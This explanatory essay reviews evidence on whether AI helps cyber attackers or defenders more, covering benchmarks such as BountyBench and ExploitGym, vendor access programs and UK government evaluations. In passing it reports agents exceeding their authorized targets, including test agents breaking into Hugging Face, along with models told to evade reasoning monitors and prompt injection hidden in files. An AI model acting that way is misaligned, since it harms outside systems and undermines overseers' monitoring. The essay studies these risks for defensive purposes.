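BountyBench, a benchmark that Zhang and Song also worked on, complicates this picture. It contains 25 real software systems and 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid people between $10 and $30,485. Agents get up to three attempts at each of three tasks: find a new vulnerability, exploit one that they have a report on, and patch one. The research agents in this table are simpler setups that the benchmark's authors built around the same kinds of model:

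| Agent | Find | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Research agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Research agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The three commercial coding agents were much better at patching than at exploiting. Some of the gap may come from refusals, since Codex CLI refused 14% of the time with o3 and 11% with o4-mini. But Claude Code never refused and still had a 30-point gap. Tools for reading and editing files seem to be a better explanation. With Codex CLI's tools, o3's patching score rose from 35% to 90%, while its exploit score rose by only 10 points. Software companies have put a lot of work into tools for editing code, which benefits defenders.

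The AI Cyber Challenge supports the same conclusion. According to Potter and colleagues, most finalists still relied heavily on traditional methods to find and trigger flaws, but made heavy use of language models to write the patches.

This counts against any claim that AI is generally better at attack than defense. It counts less against the claim about deployment, because BountyBench doesn't measure what happens after a patch passes its tests. A patch could pass and still leave a related attack open or break something the tests don't cover. And a hospital that takes more than a year to install a patch gains little from getting it a week sooner.

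Slow deployment also predates AI, so it counts toward marginal risk only if AI speeds up exploitation more than it speeds up the defenders' response. The delay will matter more for a maker of hospital equipment than for a company that runs software on its own servers and can update it for every user at once.

Potter and colleagues add that rapid progress in AI could reveal many vulnerabilities within a short time, leaving defenders with a backlog of patches while attackers could start using the flaws at once. They also hypothesize that attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program, because AI models work partly at random, and they list this among their open questions. The less the two sets of flaws overlap, the more an attacker can still find after a diligent defender has searched first and patched. The question seems important, since a small overlap would also weaken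 several of the reasons to expect defenders to catch up.

### Why the lead may not last

Potter and colleagues expect the balance to shift gradually toward defenders. As defenders find and fix more flaws, the remaining ones should get harder and more expensive to find, until many attacks are no longer worth the cost. AI could also make formal verification practical for much more software. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a given property, and it has been extremely slow. The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system core, took tens of person-years. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) cites the study for the more hopeful view that AI may let defenders work faster, more consistently and at a larger scale than people could alone.

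Large organizations also have far more money, computing power and expertise than most attackers, and survey respondents gave this as a reason for the gap to close. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counters that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computation each time someone uses them. A defender has to cover every system an attacker might reach, which may become unaffordable, while the attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. A big budget therefore helps defenders less than it seems to, unless the cost of running good models falls quickly.

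CNAS agrees that AI could come to favor attackers, partly because they can tolerate unreliable systems, but judges that AI had so far helped defenders "on balance" by letting them do more and respond in real time. The survey respondents' ratings lean toward attackers. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of AI. CNAS includes the older automated tools that defenders have used for years, whereas Potter and colleagues asked about frontier AI, which criminals could start using as soon as chatbots were public. If so, both can be right about 2025, and the study's forecast is about a change in direction. The survey's two-year horizon means the forecast runs to about mid-2027.

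AI developers can also influence the balance by giving defenders new models first. A capability in an equivalence class helps both sides equally only if both have it, and a defender with a few months' lead can fix flaws before attackers have the means to find them. Potter and colleagues mention OpenAI's early access for safety researchers as a precedent, but in 2025 they had no data on whether a head start works. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, has since found that firms with early access to a strong vulnerability-finding model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

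## The study's recommendations and the evidence of 2026

Potter and colleagues end their 2025 study by recommending that defenders get new models first. They also want more realistic tests of AI attacks, better defensive tools, safer AI agents, more openness from developers and more help for ordinary users. By late 2026 the big AI developers were doing several of these things, most visibly by controlling who could use their models for hacking. It isn't clear that the study caused any of this. OpenAI was already giving safety researchers early access to models when the study came out.

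### What the study recommends

Many earlier benchmarks only asked models questions about security or let a language model grade the answers. Potter and colleagues want agents to attack copies of real systems, with an automatic check on whether the attack worked. They want more tests of the later steps of an intrusion and measurements of how much AI helps a human attacker. People also need to check the tasks by hand, because an agent can find an easier way to the answer if a task is flawed.

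For defense, Potter and colleagues recommend agents that decide for themselves how to use security tools such as fuzzers and program analyzers. This is a change from PatchPilot, where Guo's group had argued that a fixed procedure is cheaper and more stable. They point to Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge with many agents and simpler code. Letting the model plan probably becomes more attractive as models improve. Potter and colleagues also want AI to help install patches by writing tests and resolving conflicts with other software.

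AI agents need protection too, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. The study's short-term remedies are limits on what each agent may do, isolation from other systems and real-time monitoring. Its long-term goal is mathematical proof that an agent is secure. It proposes separate proofs for the AI model and the ordinary software around it, but calls this an open challenge.

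Potter and colleagues ask developers to test models on more than hacking puzzles before release, and to share different amounts of information with the public, trusted outside parties and governments. They also recommend giving ordinary users timely warnings about suspicious messages and training suited to what they already know, though they doubt that education alone will be enough.

The recommendation that bears most directly on their forecast is to let "established defenders" use frontier AI more readily than attackers. They admit that this group is hard to define. A company that tests its clients' security and a criminal both need working exploits, and they may type the same request. The AI developer therefore has to judge the customer, which is easy when the customer is a large bank and much harder when it is a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

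### Who gets the strongest models

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program address this by approving security researchers and switching off some safeguards for them. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used both programs in *ExploitGym*. With the safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 120 working exploits. With the default filters on, it wrote none, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. Wang and colleagues used ordinary prompts, so their test doesn't measure how well the filters would work against someone trying to trick them.

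Anthropic went further in April 2026, limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview so that software companies and maintainers could find and patch flaws before models of that strength became common, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the general-release version will review code and write patches but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits. This favors defense, though it makes work somewhat harder for defenders without special access, who often need such exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

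A head start helps defenders only if they can act before attackers get similar models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured narrower gaps, though it warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. Hospitals take more than 15 months on average to deploy patches, so even the 2025 lag would have been too short for them. Early access should help most with software whose developer can update every user's copy within weeks.

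Outside testing before release is also common now. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, and the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. AISI tests models with their safeguards off, which the public can't do. Such testing partly provides the graded transparency that the study asked for, which would also have covered how developers train their models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK government has also begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defense.

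OpenAI has tried to make its agents safer by monitoring them rather than by proving them safe. Automated classifiers check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized. But when OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym, published in May 2026 by 16 authors including Guo, comes close to the kind of benchmark the study called for. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), it combined the plans of two groups, one around Zhun Wang at Berkeley and one around Nico Schiller at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Some of its authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies provided access to models and helped run some experiments, but the academic authors designed the benchmark. Decipher quotes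 Wang and Schiller, not Guo. Guo has published his views on exploits, like those on attackers and defenders, jointly with others.

The benchmark has 898 real vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. There are 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL; 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript; and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For each one, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept (PoC). It doesn't normally get the patch, which would reveal the cause. The agent has to turn the PoC into an exploit that runs unauthorized code on a separate target, which it can attack repeatedly and reset.

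Each target contains a newly generated secret, called a flag, that the agent can't read without breaking in. Submitting the flag proves that the attack worked, but the agent may have used a different flaw from the one it was given. A second AI agent therefore reads the whole attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues compared these judges with experts on 58 attempts. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. In both of its errors, Claude gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw. Claude was the only judge for Mythos Preview, so that model's total of 157 exploits may be too high by perhaps five if the same error rate held.

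Wang and colleagues can also switch standard protections on or off:

- For ordinary programs, they can randomize where code and data sit in memory, and add "stack canaries", secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten the memory next to them.
- For V8, they can randomize memory and turn on a sandbox that limits what corrupted data can reach.
- For the kernel, they can randomize memory and block a feature that gives ordinary users access to more of the kernel.

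In the main test, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the protections off. Wang and colleagues then reran the tasks that each model had solved, this time with protections on. The last three columns show the number solved before and after:

| Model | Solved, protections off | Solved again, protections on | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
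| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The other three models solved 12 tasks or fewer, and none with protections on.

The protections seem to have stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. This probably overstates their effect somewhat, because some exploits would have failed on a second attempt anyway. Real systems usually have such protections, so the success counts with them on are a better guide to the danger. Even those counts overstate the danger for V8, which the agents attacked without the rest of the browser's defenses. But nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws an attacker could exploit at all, so 157 may be a larger share of the possible total than it looks.

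GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average. Including the failures, that comes to roughly $260 per working exploit with protections off.

An attacker usually doesn't care which flaw lets them in. If we count every captured flag, Mythos Preview broke in 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times, so the two are much closer than in their official scores. Some of the extra successes may come from known flaws in old software that the models had memorized.

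The two models also solved different sets of tasks, with only 91 in common. A defender who used GPT-5.5 to decide which flaws were urgent would have missed 66 that Mythos Preview could exploit. This somewhat supports the study's hypothesis that attackers and defenders with AI will find different flaws. But ExploitGym gives the agent the flaw at the start, so it mostly tests the ability to exploit flaws rather than find them.

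Scores have risen a lot since May. OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview's earlier score of 157 was equivalent to 17.5%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI removed the usual six-hour limit for its own models, though it says this made little difference. It also gives only one score per model, without separate results for tests with protections on. To check whether Astra was remembering old flaws, OpenAI tested it on 20 V8 flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39%, while Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer of the test's limits. Memory therefore probably explains little of the improvement.

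In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model stays within its authorized target when a task is very hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The study called for realistic attack benchmarks in "controlled environments", but it discussed the quality of the tasks at much greater length than how to keep the agents contained.

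### Attack capability since the study

In 2025, Potter and colleagues wrote that AI could write simple exploits but couldn't chain several together, a claim that was out of date within about a year.

CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from Wang's group, asks an agent to write PoCs for 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The study reported a score of 17.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet with the OpenHands agent. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. Better agent software may explain part of the rise. Epoch AI found that models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks then in use, which could hide real differences between them. It found that newer benchmarks, including ExploitGym, could still show those differences. Anthropic had no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview when it released the model.

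In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on complete attacks. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No model had completed AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended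 network until April.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular runs its tests on current, real software with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better than the previous model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither model solved any in the top category.

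### Whether attackers have gained more than defenders

These results show that AI has become much better at attacking, but they don't confirm the forecast that attackers would gain more than defenders. Potter and colleagues list CyberGym as both an attack benchmark and a defense benchmark, because defenders also need PoCs to confirm flaws and test patches. ExploitGym has no patching tasks, and nobody defended Zero Energy.

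Evidence about the balance between offense and defense has to come from outside the laboratory. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after AISI's result in December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now. This advice was about preparing for attacks and did not measure how many had happened.

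Some evidence shows gains for defenders, mostly in finding flaws and writing patches. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *BountyBench* that commercial coding agents were better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. Mosk found that companies with early access more than doubled their disclosures, which suggests that defenders are finding more flaws in practice. The National Academies' more hopeful view of defense concerns what AI could do rather than what it has done. None of these sources measures whether organizations now install patches faster, although the study predicted that defenders would struggle most with that step.

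How much this matters depends on how quickly an organization already patches. A system is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day its owner installs the patch:

$$\text{exposure} = \max(0,\; t_{\text{patch}} - t_{\text{exploit}})$$

As an illustration, suppose AI cuts the time to a working exploit from 30 days after disclosure to one day. A hospital that takes 471 days to patch would go from 441 days of exposure to 470, an increase of 7%. A company that patches in 35 days would go from 5 days to 34, almost seven times as long. The hospital is still much worse off, especially if easier exploit development leads attackers to go after flaws they used to ignore. But faster exploits could make the biggest difference to organizations that used to patch quickly enough to be fairly safe. To get back to 5 days of exposure, the company would have to patch within 6 days.
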